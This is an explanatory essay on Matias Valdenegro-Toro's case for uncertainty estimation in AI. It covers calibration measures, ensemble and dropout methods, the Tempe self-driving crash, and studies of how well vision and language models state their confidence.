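# Matias Valdenegro-Toro's case for uncertainty estimation as a foundation of trustworthy and safe AI

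## What Valdenegro-Toro argues, and what his 2021 survey found

Matias Valdenegro-Toro is an assistant professor of machine learning at the University of Groningen. He works on uncertainty estimation, also called uncertainty quantification, which covers methods that make a model report how likely its output is to be wrong along with the output. His staff page, *M.A. (Matias) Valdenegro Toro, Dr*, lists a 2019 PhD from Heriot-Watt University on detecting marine debris and a research post at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence in Bremen from 2018 to 2022. A later version of the page describes his aim as models that can answer "I don't know".

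Since 2021, Valdenegro-Toro has argued that models used around people need to be able to estimate their own uncertainty. He first made the case for computer vision, where neural networks label or locate things in images.

### Confidence, calibration and two kinds of uncertainty

A network that classifies images usually ends in a function called softmax, which turns raw scores into positive numbers, one per class, that sum to one. The class with the largest number is the network's answer, and that number is its confidence, the probability it assigns to that answer. Softmax does not guarantee that this confidence matches how often the network's answers are correct.

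Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers a calibrated model gives at 90% confidence, 90% are right. Overconfidence is confidence higher than accuracy, and underconfidence is the reverse. The usual summary figure is the expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, one sorts the predictions into groups by confidence, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averages the gaps, weighted by group size:

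ECE = Σᵢ (|Bᵢ| / N) × |acc(Bᵢ) − conf(Bᵢ)|

Here N is the number of predictions, |Bᵢ| the number in group i, acc(Bᵢ) the share of them that are right and conf(Bᵢ) their mean confidence. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions at 90% confidence and 60 are right. The gap is 30 points, and if there are no other predictions, the ECE is 0.30. If the model then makes 300 predictions at 70% confidence and 210 are right, that group has no gap and three quarters of the weight, so the ECE drops to 0.075 even though the first 100 predictions haven't improved. For this reason, Valdenegro-Toro's lecture *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning* (2021) also covers the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any group, which stays at 0.30. He said the maximum calibration error should be close to zero in autonomous driving.

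A model can pass all these tests and still be useless for deciding which answers to distrust. If it gives every answer 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time, its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The ability to separate them is called discrimination, and a system that is supposed to decline hard cases needs it at least as much as calibration.

Uncertainty has two sources. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the data, as when a sensor is noisy or one annotator calls a face angry and another calls it neutral. More training data does not remove it. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more or better training data can reduce it. Valdenegro-Toro sets out his case in *I Find Your Lack of Uncertainty in Computer Vision Disturbing* (2021), which shows the difference on a toy problem. Networks learn a noisy sine wave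 from points between −π and π, then predict values outside that range. The ordinary network's predictions there are wrong, with no indication that anything has changed. The variance of a deep ensemble, which is several copies of a network trained from different random starts, rises sharply there.

His standard teaching example is a classifier trained on dogs and cats and then shown a picture of a human. Its two softmax probabilities must sum to one, so the answer will be "dog" or "cat". In his 2021 talk to a meetup in Cologne, *Uncertainty Quantification in Computer Vision and Robotics*, the slide also includes a picture of a dog and a cat together, and he asks what output probabilities would make sense. Fifty-fifty looks reasonable for the dog and cat together, since that picture is ambiguous. It is also about the best the network can do for the human, a kind of thing it has never seen,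 so the probabilities can't distinguish a picture that fits both classes from one that fits neither.

### The argument

Valdenegro-Toro argues that neural networks often make errors with high confidence, and that people act on a system's reported confidence. He concludes that a model without calibrated epistemic uncertainty is dangerous wherever its errors can hurt someone, and that all computer vision applications should therefore use "only methods producing calibrated epistemic uncertainty".

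He supports the claim about confident errors with a 2017 study of calibration by Chuan Guo and colleagues, and with examples of his own. Mask R-CNN, a widely used network that outlines objects in photographs, labelled an okonomiyaki (a Japanese savoury pancake) a bowl with 73% confidence and a pizza with 78%. In a food photograph converted to greyscale, it labelled plates of food as people, with 77% and 81% confidence. When a different network, trained to divide street scenes into regions, was given a railway scene far from its training data, it showed high uncertainty only along the borders between regions.

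A single error at 78% confidence, like the pizza, does not show that a model is overconfident. A calibrated model gets 22% of its answers at that confidence wrong, and the pizza could be one of them. Valdenegro-Toro's definition does not account for this. He counts any wrong prediction as overconfident if its confidence exceeds 1/C, where C is the number of classes. A softmax classifier's confidences sum to one, so the highest always exceeds 1/C unless they are all equal, and practically every error qualifies. With a thousand classes, a wrong answer at 2% confidence would count as overconfident, even though 2% indicates strong doubt. Even a perfectly calibrated model would be counted as overconfident on nearly every mistake, and no uncertainty method could prevent this without eliminating the mistakes themselves.

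This definition does little to weaken his argument, because he doesn't need it. In the same paper, he explains reliability diagrams, which plot accuracy against confidence for groups of predictions. There, overconfidence has its proper meaning of confidence that exceeds accuracy across many predictions. Guo and colleagues' result concerns this kind of overconfidence, so it can support the first step of his argument.

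Valdenegro-Toro gives less support for his claim about how people respond to confidence estimates. He writes that overconfident predictions give users a false sense of security and that users will read low confidence as a sign not to trust a prediction. He cites a 1996 psychology paper on how well humans reason with probabilities, but offers no measurements of doctors or drivers using a vision system. His view that they would adjust their trust to the stated confidence is therefore a plausible assumption.

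Valdenegro-Toro asks for epistemic uncertainty because he holds that correcting a network's confidence after training, so that it matches accuracy on a test set, generally does not produce good uncertainty estimates. The correction fits familiar data, and he worries about inputs unlike the training data, such as an image of a human given to a network trained on dogs and cats. He calls detecting these out-of-distribution inputs the most important application of uncertainty estimation. This explains why he wants epistemic uncertainty, but not why he wants it in all systems. The danger he describes arises where errors can injure people, and his own survey includes robots that look for fruit. A grower whose robot misidentifies a strawberry loses money, and can weigh that loss against the expense of running a heavier model.

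Valdenegro-Toro makes the same case in his teaching. In the Cologne talk of May 2021, under the heading "Safe and Trustable Robots", he pointed to experimental self-driving cars that had hit pedestrians in conditions their developers had not considered. In the July lecture he said the goal was for a model to be able to answer two questions: "Do I know that I do not know?" and "Can I refuse to provide an answer?" He also said that practically all medical applications require correct epistemic uncertainty estimates, both for regulatory approval and to be useful to doctors, and that low confidence might be a reason to order further tests. He and M. Zullich taught *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning*, a course at the European Summer School on AI, from 24 to 28 July 2023, according to his research profile at the University of Groningen. The course abstract opens with the example of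 the dogs, the cats and the human, and lists safety when working with humans first among the practical consequences.

Valdenegro-Toro was more cautious in the July lecture than in the paper's slogan. He warned that some familiar inputs still produce high uncertainty and some unfamiliar ones low uncertainty, and that nobody can guarantee performance on out-of-distribution inputs. Uncertainty should show people where to look more closely, he said, "instead of enabling fully automatic processing". Both 2021 talks also include a ladder of robot abilities by Niko Sünderhauf and colleagues that puts calibrated uncertainty on level 1 and the reliable identification of unknown objects on level 2. A system at level 1 could therefore meet the slogan's standard and still classify a human as a dog.

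### Sixteen applications

Valdenegro-Toro surveyed published computer vision applications to show how far practice was from this standard. In the abstract he calls the work a meta-analysis and says that "most if not all" applications lack proper epistemic uncertainty estimation. In the body he calls it a small survey, which is the better description. He chose applications based on the popularity of the method, their interest to society (such as medicine and agriculture) and whether they involved humans and their surroundings. He left out work whose main results came from simulation or unrealistic data.

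The table's sixteen entries include breast cancer screening, COVID-19 detection on chest X-rays, pedestrian tracking, drones, robot grasping and a self-driving car. Fifteen are marked "None" under "Uncertainty?", including a 2017 paper that Valdenegro-Toro co-authored on recognising emotions in faces.

"None" means that the developers used no method designed to measure uncertainty. Some of these systems still output confidence figures. According to the table's comments, the drone outputs collision probabilities and the grasping robot outputs probabilities for grip angles, both uncalibrated. Some methods for measuring uncertainty were available. A second table lists nine probabilistic variants of six popular vision networks, and by his assessment six of the nine capture epistemic uncertainty. Faster R-CNN, the detector behind three of the sixteen applications, has two such variants. For Mask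 R-CNN, which is behind two more, he lists only one variant, and it captures only aleatoric uncertainty. So the gap was due partly to neglect and partly to a lack of tools. He thinks the biggest barrier was the amount of computation required, because the main methods run a model many times for each answer.

The one exception is the breast cancer system, which Scott McKinney and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2020. Valdenegro-Toro says it combined three object detectors to raise accuracy. Disagreement among the three already provided a measure of the system's uncertainty, but the developers did not pass it on to the user, most likely a physician.

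He uses that case to illustrate one of three mistakes he finds in the field, which is having an uncertainty method but not acting on the result. The second is using no method at all, as in the other fifteen entries. The third is using the wrong kind. For example, a developer can add a second output that learns how noisy the data are, which takes little extra computation, and then expect it to flag unfamiliar inputs. That output measures aleatoric uncertainty, so it will not flag them reliably.

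Valdenegro-Toro picked the sixteen entries by hand, partly for popularity and social interest, so the survey cannot be used to estimate the share of all applications that lacked an uncertainty estimation method. If he had drawn them at random, finding fifteen without a method would put the true share between about 70% and nearly 100%, with 95% confidence, which would be good evidence for "most". The entries are also research publications from 2015 to 2021, some of which introduce general-purpose methods. What companies had built into their products was mostly not visible, and Valdenegro-Toro himself lists openness among the field's challenges because outsiders often do not know which models an application uses. Leaving out uncertainty estimation was probably common among researchers at the time, but the survey cannot establish how common.

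### The Tempe crash

Valdenegro-Toro cites a fatal crash as an example of what can happen when a detector misses an object. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. He attributes such accidents to situations absent from the training data, and concludes that out-of-distribution detection matters. The investigation by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) supports a somewhat different lesson.

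The car's sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
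| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between the two paths above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

The software labeled unknown objects "other", which was a crude way of recording that it could not identify what was in front of the car. Its constant switching between labels was a further sign of this uncertainty. But each change of label erased the object's tracking history, so the software repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a new object with no past movement. When the software could not identify an object and labeled it "other", the planner treated it as stationary and ignored it unless it was directly in the car's path.

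The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had built in this delay out of concern about false alarms. With 0.2 seconds left, the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits, and the design did not allow hard braking just to make a crash less severe. The car instead sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown.

This is much closer to a failure to act on uncertainty, a mistake Valdenegro-Toro describes, than to a missing uncertainty signal. The label "other" is not a calibrated probability, and the NTSB's account gives no confidence figures, so a proper estimate of epistemic uncertainty might have raised a stronger warning. But the same planner would have applied the same rules to it. The NTSB found that the design made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, and it did not trace the failure to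 gaps in training data. Uber's test cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect such pedestrians there.

Uber's repairs also suggest this. The company made the software keep an object's history when its label changed, removed the one-second delay and allowed emergency braking to reduce the force of a crash, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, which lists no uncertainty method among the repairs. Uber then ran the sensor data from Tempe through the new version and reported that it would have recognised a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact and started braking more than 4 seconds before it. That version contained other changes, so the simulation cannot show which repair mattered most.

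The car also had a human operator, whose job was to take over when the software failed. Valdenegro-Toro describes handing control to a human as the ideal response when a car's perception is too uncertain. The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause of the crash, and judged that an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid it or lessen the impact. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes, the final time from six seconds before impact until about one second before. An alert when the software first failed to identify an object might have made her look up five seconds before impact. But it would also have sounded for every other object the software could not identify, and an operator who hears such alerts all day may learn to ignore them.

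## How a network estimates its uncertainty and decides not to answer

How often a system raises an alert depends on how it measures uncertainty and on the level of uncertainty that triggers one. The main methods Valdenegro-Toro teaches collect several predictions for the same input and measure how much they differ.

### From several predictions to one decision

A deep ensemble takes its predictions from separately trained copies of the network, often five of them. The copies mostly agree on familiar inputs because the training data pushed them all towards the same answers. Their answers can differ widely on unfamiliar inputs, where the training data didn't push them to agree.

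Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random share of the network's units at each step, so that the network does not depend on a few of them. Developers normally turn it off after training. With Monte Carlo dropout, they leave it on, so each run on the same picture uses a slightly different network and gives a slightly different answer. Under some assumptions, these runs approximate a sample from the networks that would fit the training data.

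From here on the two methods work alike, as Valdenegro-Toro set out in his July 2021 lecture. The system averages the softmax probabilities class by class and computes the entropy of the average:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

The sum runs over the classes. Entropy is zero when one class has all the probability. With two classes, its maximum is 1 bit, reached when each has a probability of 50%. If the output is a number, such as a distance, the standard deviation of the predictions replaces entropy. The system answers if the result is below a threshold, and abstains or defers to a person or a better model if it is above.

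Ten runs take ten times the computation of one. An ensemble also multiplies the training and storage required. In the lecture, Valdenegro-Toro said that sampling methods generally need 100 to 1,000 samples for a good approximation. But his own code examples use five ensemble members or ten dropout runs, and most of the studies below use five or ten members, or 20 to 50 runs. He has proposed a variant that needs fewer resources, the sub-ensemble, whose members share their early layers and differ only in the last layers.

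### Where to set the threshold

The right threshold depends on how bad an error is compared with a deferral. Suppose an error has a penalty of 100 and passing a case to a person has a penalty of 5. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, the average penalty for answering is 100 × (1 − p), which is less than 5 only when p is above 95%. If the person also gets 3% of these cases wrong, the average penalty for deferring rises to 8, and the threshold drops to 92%.

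This rule works only if the confidence is accurate. A model might assign 99% confidence to a group of cases but get only 75% of them right. At 99% confidence, the expected loss from answering is 1 per case, below the loss of 5 from deferring, so the model answers. The actual average loss is 25. A calibrated model would have assigned 75% confidence and deferred every case. That reduces the loss, but it also sends the person all the cases the model had right. The model could answer those itself only with better discrimination, meaning confidence that better separates right answers from wrong ones.

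Good abstention may not require an ensemble. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) compared 18 uncertainty methods on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. It measured accuracy on the images left after each method rejected those it rated most uncertain, at every rejection rate from none to all. Nearly all the methods scored within a narrow range, and only a few beat an ordinary network that used none of them. Most were also about as good as the ordinary network at separating right answers from wrong ones.

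Temperature scaling, which adjusts a trained network's confidence with a single number fitted on held-out data, greatly reduced the expected calibration error but did not rank the images any better. It adds almost no computation. On familiar photographs, a developer could therefore get most of what the cost rule needs without running a model many times. Valdenegro-Toro's case for methods that need more computation has to depend on their ability to identify the source of the uncertainty or recognise unfamiliar inputs.

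### Telling the two kinds of uncertainty apart

The source of the uncertainty determines what the system should do next. *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement* (De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues, 2026), which Valdenegro-Toro co-authored, gives the example of two pictures that a network cannot classify. One shows an unfamiliar object in plain view. This uncertainty is epistemic, and a person may well recognise the object. In the other, something hides the object completely. This uncertainty is aleatoric, and a person would do no better, so the system should take a new picture.

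The most common way to separate the two starts from the total entropy, which is the entropy of the averaged prediction. The average of the members' own entropies is the aleatoric part, and whatever remains is the epistemic part. Two small ensembles choosing between two classes show how it works:

| Members' probabilities | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) | 1 bit | 0.47 | 0.53 |
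| (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 | 0 |

The members of the first ensemble are each fairly confident but contradict each other, which suggests that the training data did not determine the answer. In the second ensemble, both members give even odds. A threshold on total entropy would treat the two cases the same way.

Because the formula finds the epistemic part by subtraction, its estimate can be zero even when the object is unfamiliar. With two classes, the total cannot exceed 1 bit, and if every member gives even odds, the aleatoric part takes up all of it. De Jong and colleagues show this weakness on artificial data that get noisier from left to right. The epistemic estimate rose beyond the left edge of the training data, as it should, but not beyond the noisy right edge.

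*A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori, 2022) tested another approach, in which each network outputs a mean and a variance for every raw score. The average of the variances estimates aleatoric uncertainty, and the variance of the means estimates epistemic uncertainty. Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal devised this approach for Monte Carlo dropout, and the 2022 paper extended it to other methods, including ensembles and Flipout, which learns a range of values for each weight instead of a single one.

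Their first test used a wavy curve whose noise grows from left to right. The noise kept growing beyond the training range, but the aleatoric estimates of the ensemble and Flipout stayed flat. The second test used photographs of faces, with ten people's judgements of the emotion in each. Flipout gave zero epistemic uncertainty for every face they examined. Ensembles did best overall, but the aleatoric and epistemic estimates influenced each other, which they should not. For the faces, they only inspected results for the five most ambiguous test images, which is not enough to measure the size of any problem they found.

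Mucsányi and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the aleatoric and epistemic estimates for the twelve methods on ImageNet to which they could apply the entropy formula. It ranged from 0.78 to 0.99, so when one estimate was high, the other usually was too. Some correlation is unavoidable, because ambiguous images are also rarer in ImageNet and the network knows less about them. Using a second formula, they put that unavoidable part at no more than 0.45. They concluded that no existing formula separates the two kinds of uncertainty.

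De Jong and colleagues object to using correlation as the test. If the two real uncertainties rise and fall together in a dataset, accurate estimates of them must as well, so a high correlation does not prove failure. They propose deliberately changing one kind of uncertainty and checking whether only the matching estimate changes.

In their first experiment, they trained networks on between 1% and 100% of the data. Using less data increases epistemic uncertainty but leaves the noise in the data unchanged. In the second, they shuffled between 0% and 100% of the training labels, which adds aleatoric uncertainty. They used the drop in accuracy to measure how much uncertainty each change added, and correlated it with their estimates of both kinds of uncertainty. The table gives the absolute values of these correlations for deep ensembles with the entropy formula. CIFAR-10 is a set of small photographs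 in ten classes.

| Change | Estimate | Ideal | CIFAR-10 | Brain signals | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | Epistemic | 1 | 0.958 | 0.976 | 0.974 |
| Amount of data | Aleatoric | 0 | 0.902 | 0.965 | 0.947 |
| Shuffled labels | Aleatoric | 1 | 0.927 | 0.996 | 0.999 |
| Shuffled labels | Epistemic | 0 | 0.312 | 0.932 | 0.015 |

Each estimate follows the uncertainty it is meant to measure, but the aleatoric estimate also changes with the amount of training data. On CIFAR-10 it rose as the data increased, so a network trained on little data would understate how much of its uncertainty comes from the image. On brain signals, noisy labels also raised the epistemic estimate, so a system relying on it would keep referring cases to people who cannot help.

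The best result is on ImageNet, where label noise barely affected the epistemic estimate. This is encouraging because that estimate is the one that should trigger a call to a person. But the result comes from a single run of a three-network ensemble at four levels of label noise, and a correlation near zero over four points can also come from an estimate that rises and then falls.

The objection to correlation is sound, but it does not by itself explain why Mucsányi and colleagues found correlations of at least 0.78 where they expected at most 0.45. De Jong and colleagues suggest this is because the benchmark started from pretrained networks, whereas their own ImageNet ensemble was trained from scratch. When they adapted an ImageNet-pretrained network to CIFAR-10, both correlations that should have been zero were above 0.9. This may explain the disagreement, but it is a problem for developers,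 who often start from a pretrained network to save time and data.

These figures are also all averages over whole datasets, while a robot has to decide about a single picture. De Jong and colleagues acknowledge this, and write that separated uncertainties "are not ready to be trusted out-of-the-box". So a system can reasonably use total uncertainty to decide whether to answer, but using the separate uncertainties to choose between calling a person and taking another picture needs testing on the specific task first.

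### Inputs unlike the training data

Valdenegro-Toro wanted epistemic uncertainty mainly to catch out-of-distribution inputs, and his own examples show how hard that is. In his 2021 paper, a network trained on street scenes did not flag a railway scene as uncertain. He does not mention an ensemble or dropout in that example, so it may be evidence only against relying on an ordinary network's entropy. In the lecture, a network that did use dropout was trained on handwritten digits and then given pictures of clothes. Some of the pictures produced an entropy above 2, higher than for the digits listed on the slide, but others produced an entropy below 0.00001. No workable threshold would have caught those, so they would not have reached the human review he recommends for uncertain cases.

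*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared many methods on data that had shifted away from the training set. Valdenegro-Toro cites its finding that uncertainty estimates get worse as images become more corrupted. Mucsányi and colleagues later saw the same on CIFAR-10 but not on ImageNet, where the estimates separated right answers from wrong ones almost as well as before, even when blurring and other damage cut accuracy to below 25%. Mucsányi's team suggests that the variety of photographs in ImageNet may be the reason. If so, the 2019 result matters most for systems trained on small datasets, which are common in medicine and robotics.

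Unlike a damaged photograph of a dog, an image from a class the network never learned has no correct label among the network's possible answers. De Jong and colleagues left one class out of training and checked whether its members produced higher uncertainty than the familiar classes. The usual score is the AUROC, the chance that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a random familiar one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect detection scores 1. For deep ensembles on CIFAR-10, the epistemic estimate scored 0.701 and the aleatoric estimate 0.689. These results suggest that the two kinds of uncertainty work about equally well for this task and that neither is reliable, although Valdenegro-Toro had argued in 2021 that it requires epistemic uncertainty.

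### Brain signals

The hardest tests so far come from brain-computer interfaces, which turn brain activity into commands for a device. In the type the Groningen group studies, scalp electrodes record signals while a person imagines a movement, and a classifier predicts which movement it was. The device should not respond if the person is doing something else.

Mulder, Valdenegro-Toro and colleagues (2026), in *The Challenge of Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Motor Imagery BCIs*, trained classifiers on three of four classes, such as left hand, right hand and feet, and tested whether seven methods could detect the fourth. They used three datasets with 83 people in total, and in one of the datasets people actually made the movements. Monte Carlo dropout, with 50 runs, did best overall, and its median AUROC was 0.597, 0.737 and 0.679 on the three datasets. Deep ensembles of five networks scored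 0.542, 0.580 and 0.686, which was not significantly better than the confidence of a single ordinary network.

A score of 0.597 means that an unfamiliar signal gets higher uncertainty than a familiar one only about six times in ten. In some runs the methods did worse than chance, giving more uncertainty to movements the classifier had learned than to the one it had not. Mulder and colleagues attribute this to noise in the scalp signals, which makes uncertainty high even for familiar movements, so unfamiliar ones hardly stand out.

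They also found that detection was better where classification was better, and expect more accurate classifiers to detect more. They may be right, but the correlation could also reflect differences between users, because some people produce clearer signals than others, which would help with both tasks. In that case, a better classifier might do less for people whose signals are poor.

Simpler models may be better calibrated than neural networks. *Uncertainty Quantification for Motor Imagery BCI* (Suurmeijer, de Jong and colleagues, 2025), which Valdenegro-Toro co-authored, compared neural networks with two older kinds of classifier. The older classifiers avoided the overconfidence typical of neural networks. One was underconfident, but temperature scaling fixed that. These two gave the best uncertainty estimates, while deep ensembles and standard networks gave the best classifications. A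 developer may therefore have to choose between fewer errors and a better idea of when errors are likely. The cost rule above offers a way to choose, since it assigns a penalty to both errors and deferrals.

### Radiotherapy

Valdenegro-Toro has made some of his strongest claims for uncertainty estimation in medicine. In *An evaluation of uncertainty quantification methods and measures*, MacRae, van der Hoek and colleagues (2026) tested it with him on models that predict how patients with head and neck cancer will fare after radiotherapy. Two models predict side effects (difficulty swallowing and a dry mouth) six months later, and two others predict survival and tumour control after two years. The team compared 50 dropout runs, ensembles of ten networks, and a method that makes 50 altered versions of each patient's data, for example by rotating the scans.

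They then removed the patients with the most uncertain predictions, a few at a time, until half were left. With dropout or an ensemble, the swallowing model's accuracy rose from 0.8 to over 0.9. Accuracy also rose for the other three outcomes. This is direct evidence that doctors can use uncertainty to decide which predictions to check.

To achieve this gain, doctors would have had to assess about 120 of the 241 patients in the side-effect test group without the model's help. Part of the gain may also have been easy to achieve, if the patients left at the end were simply those at obviously low risk. Only 22% of patients had swallowing difficulties, so predicting "no difficulty" for everyone would be right 78% of the time, nearly as often as the model. The team also did not run the same removal test on the ordinary network's own probabilities, so the result does not show that ten networks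 sort patients better than one.

The epistemic part of the entropy formula was the least stable measure, while total entropy worked more consistently. MacRae and colleagues explain that the epistemic part is the difference between two small numbers, so random variation between runs can swamp it. They advise against using it for predictions like these.

For use in a clinic, they suggest using past patients to find the uncertainty level below which predictions reach a chosen accuracy, such as 90% or 95%, and flagging new patients above that level. The uncertainty score then doesn't have to be a calibrated probability. But the method assumes that new patients resemble past ones, and all the patients in the study came from one hospital. Another hospital may plan treatment differently or see different patients, so a cutoff chosen in Groningen could let through more errors there without anyone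 noticing.

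## Whether language models know when they are unsure

A hospital can train ten copies of its own network and compare their predictions, but someone using a commercial chatbot can't, because the company keeps the network to itself and often shows only text. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). But Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) point out in *Know What You do Not Know* that users of the leading models could not see those probabilities. Valdenegro-Toro's group therefore turned to verbalized confidence, the figure a model states when asked how sure it is.

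When a language model states its confidence as "95%", it produces that figure in the same way as the rest of its text, and nothing guarantees that the figure reflects how likely the answer is to be right. The figure is less closely tied to the answer than a softmax probability, which is also used to pick the answer. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (2023) found that models mostly stated figures between 80% and 100%, in multiples of five, and suggested that the models might be imitating the way people talk about confidence.

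### Stated confidence in December 2023

In *Overconfidence is Key*, Groot and Valdenegro-Toro (2024) tested six models that newer ones have since replaced. The four tested on text were GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 from OpenAI, LLaMA-2-70b from Meta and PaLM 2 from Google. Each classified 100 film review snippets as positive or negative and answered 100 maths word problems, rating its confidence in every answer from 0 to 100%.

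The expected calibration error shows how far confidence is from accuracy, but not in which direction. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro therefore introduced the net calibration error (NCE), which keeps the sign:

NCE = Σᵢ (|Bᵢ| / N) × (acc(Bᵢ) − conf(Bᵢ))

A negative NCE means overconfidence and a positive one means underconfidence. NCE weights each group by its size, so it equals overall accuracy minus average confidence, and errors in opposite directions cancel. Suppose a model gives half its answers at 90% confidence and gets 60% of them right, and gives the other half at 50% confidence and gets 80% right. Its NCE is zero, but its ECE is 30 points, so a reader needs both measures.

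| Task | Model | Accuracy (%) | Stated confidence (%) | ECE | NCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | GPT-4 | 92.0 | 78.5 | 13.5 | 13.5 |
| Sentiment | GPT-3.5 | 77.0 | 76.9 | 3.55 | 0.15 |
| Sentiment | LLaMA-2-70b | 91.0 | 80.6 | 13.4 | 10.4 |
| Sentiment | PaLM 2 | 90.0 | 79.4 | 14.0 | 10.6 |
| Maths | GPT-4 | 93.0 | 99.8 | 7.2 | −6.8 |
| Maths | GPT-3.5 | 25.0 | 99.8 | 74.8 | −74.8 |
| Maths | LLaMA-2-70b | 43.0 | 94.7 | 51.7 | −51.7 |
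| Maths | PaLM 2 | 56.0 | 99.6 | 43.6 | −43.6 |

Stated confidence depended much more on the task than on how well the model did it. All four models stated an average confidence between 76% and 81% on sentiment and above 94% on maths, while their accuracy on maths ranged from 25% to 93%. GPT-3.5 was the best calibrated of the four on sentiment and the worst on maths.

GPT-4 looked fairly well calibrated on maths because it was usually right. Groot and Valdenegro-Toro raise this possibility, and their figures support it. GPT-4's average confidence over 100 problems was 99.8%, a total shortfall from full confidence of about 20 percentage points. Even if the whole shortfall had come from its seven wrong answers, their average confidence would still have been about 97%, too high to be a useful warning.

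The maths prompt also forbade intermediate steps, which probably lowered the accuracy of the weaker models. GPT-3.5 might have done much better if it could have written out its working. But a model that could judge its own chances of being right would have lowered its confidence under this restriction, and GPT-3.5 did not.

The other two models, GPT-4V and Google's Gemini Pro Vision, answered questions about 39 photographs taken in Japan, which had never been online and so could not have been in the models' training data. Some questions were close to impossible, such as how many birds are in a large flock. GPT-4V was right 51.2% of the time and its average confidence was 62.6%, while Gemini Pro Vision was right 50.0% of the time and its average confidence was 88.4%. Since their accuracy was nearly the same, higher accuracy can't explain GPT-4V's better calibration here. GPT-4V declined to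 count the birds and gave its confidence as 0%, while Gemini Pro Vision said there were 100, with 80% confidence. But GPT-4V was also 100% confident that a photograph of five octopuses showed only one.

With so few photographs, chance alone could move an accuracy figure by about 15 points either way. Chance could therefore explain GPT-4V's gap of 11 points but not Gemini Pro Vision's gap of 38, so the results do not establish that GPT-4V was overconfident.

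### Damaged photographs

A model that is unsure about a clear photograph should be even less sure about a blurred one. Borszukovszki and colleagues tested this with GPT-4V, Gemini Pro Vision and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. They used 36 everyday questions about images from a public dataset, plus 29 hard questions and 13 counting tasks from the Japanese set. They gave each model every image intact and with three kinds of damage (random noise, blur and JPEG compression), each at five levels of severity. They then checked the more than 3,700 answers by hand.

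As the damage got worse, accuracy fell but confidence did not fall with it. When asked what was on a sheep, GPT-4V correctly named its ear tag with 95% confidence. After the researchers added moderate noise to the image, it answered that there was nothing unusual, again with 95% confidence. On the hard questions, calibration error rose with severity for all nine combinations of model and damage type. On the everyday questions, the rise was small for blur and compression, where accuracy held up better. The 3,700 answers come from 78 questions that each model saw 16 times, so they are good evidence of the effect of damage but weaker evidence of how the models would do on other questions. The researchers' argument that the number of answers makes up for the small number of images is therefore only partly true.

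For the counting tasks, the models had to give a range that they were 95% sure contained the right number. In most cases, fewer than a quarter of the ranges contained it. Often the model's best guess was close but its range was too narrow. Out of 208 requests, GPT-4V declined nine, Gemini Pro Vision two and Claude none.

GPT-4V declined the hard questions most often and had the lowest calibration error on them. The researchers left refusals out of the scores, so GPT-4V may have been scored on easier images. But for Valdenegro-Toro's purposes, a refusal on an unreadable image is a success, since it lets the system pass the case to a person.

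### Eighty models, and words instead of numbers

Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a large set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and compared three measures of confidence. One was the stated number. Another was the average probability of the tokens in the response:

confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

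This measure also has a weakness, because a model can state the same fact every time but word it in several ways, which lowers the probability of each token. The third measure used a second language model to turn hedging words, such as "probably" and "might", into a score. It performed best, by roughly 10% on both calibration and discrimination.

This suggests that the Groningen studies, which asked for numbers, may have understated how well language models can express their uncertainty. But Tao and colleagues checked the second model's judgement only in a small experiment. The second model also gave high uncertainty to small models' responses that ignored the instructions. Many of those responses were wrong, so part of the apparent success at separating right answers from wrong ones came from detecting ignored instructions. A person may also read the words differently from the second model.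 *"Very Likely" Means "Uncertain"?* (2026) is about how models and people use such words differently. A doctor who takes "very likely" to mean 90% would be misled by a model that uses it for 60%.

The larger study confirms what GPT-4's maths results showed. GPT-4.1 was among the most accurate models but had poor uncertainty estimates, while a version of Qwen3 that was about 15 points less accurate had some of the best. When Tao and colleagues measured calibration and discrimination from hedging words, the two were also almost unrelated across models.

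Models that reason at length before answering did better, making over 20% fewer highly overconfident predictions. In *Seeing is Believing, but How Much?*, Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2025) found that models that reason about images also did better, although many vision-language models remained poorly calibrated. In August 2026, *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* still called overconfidence a "consolidated finding" about language models.

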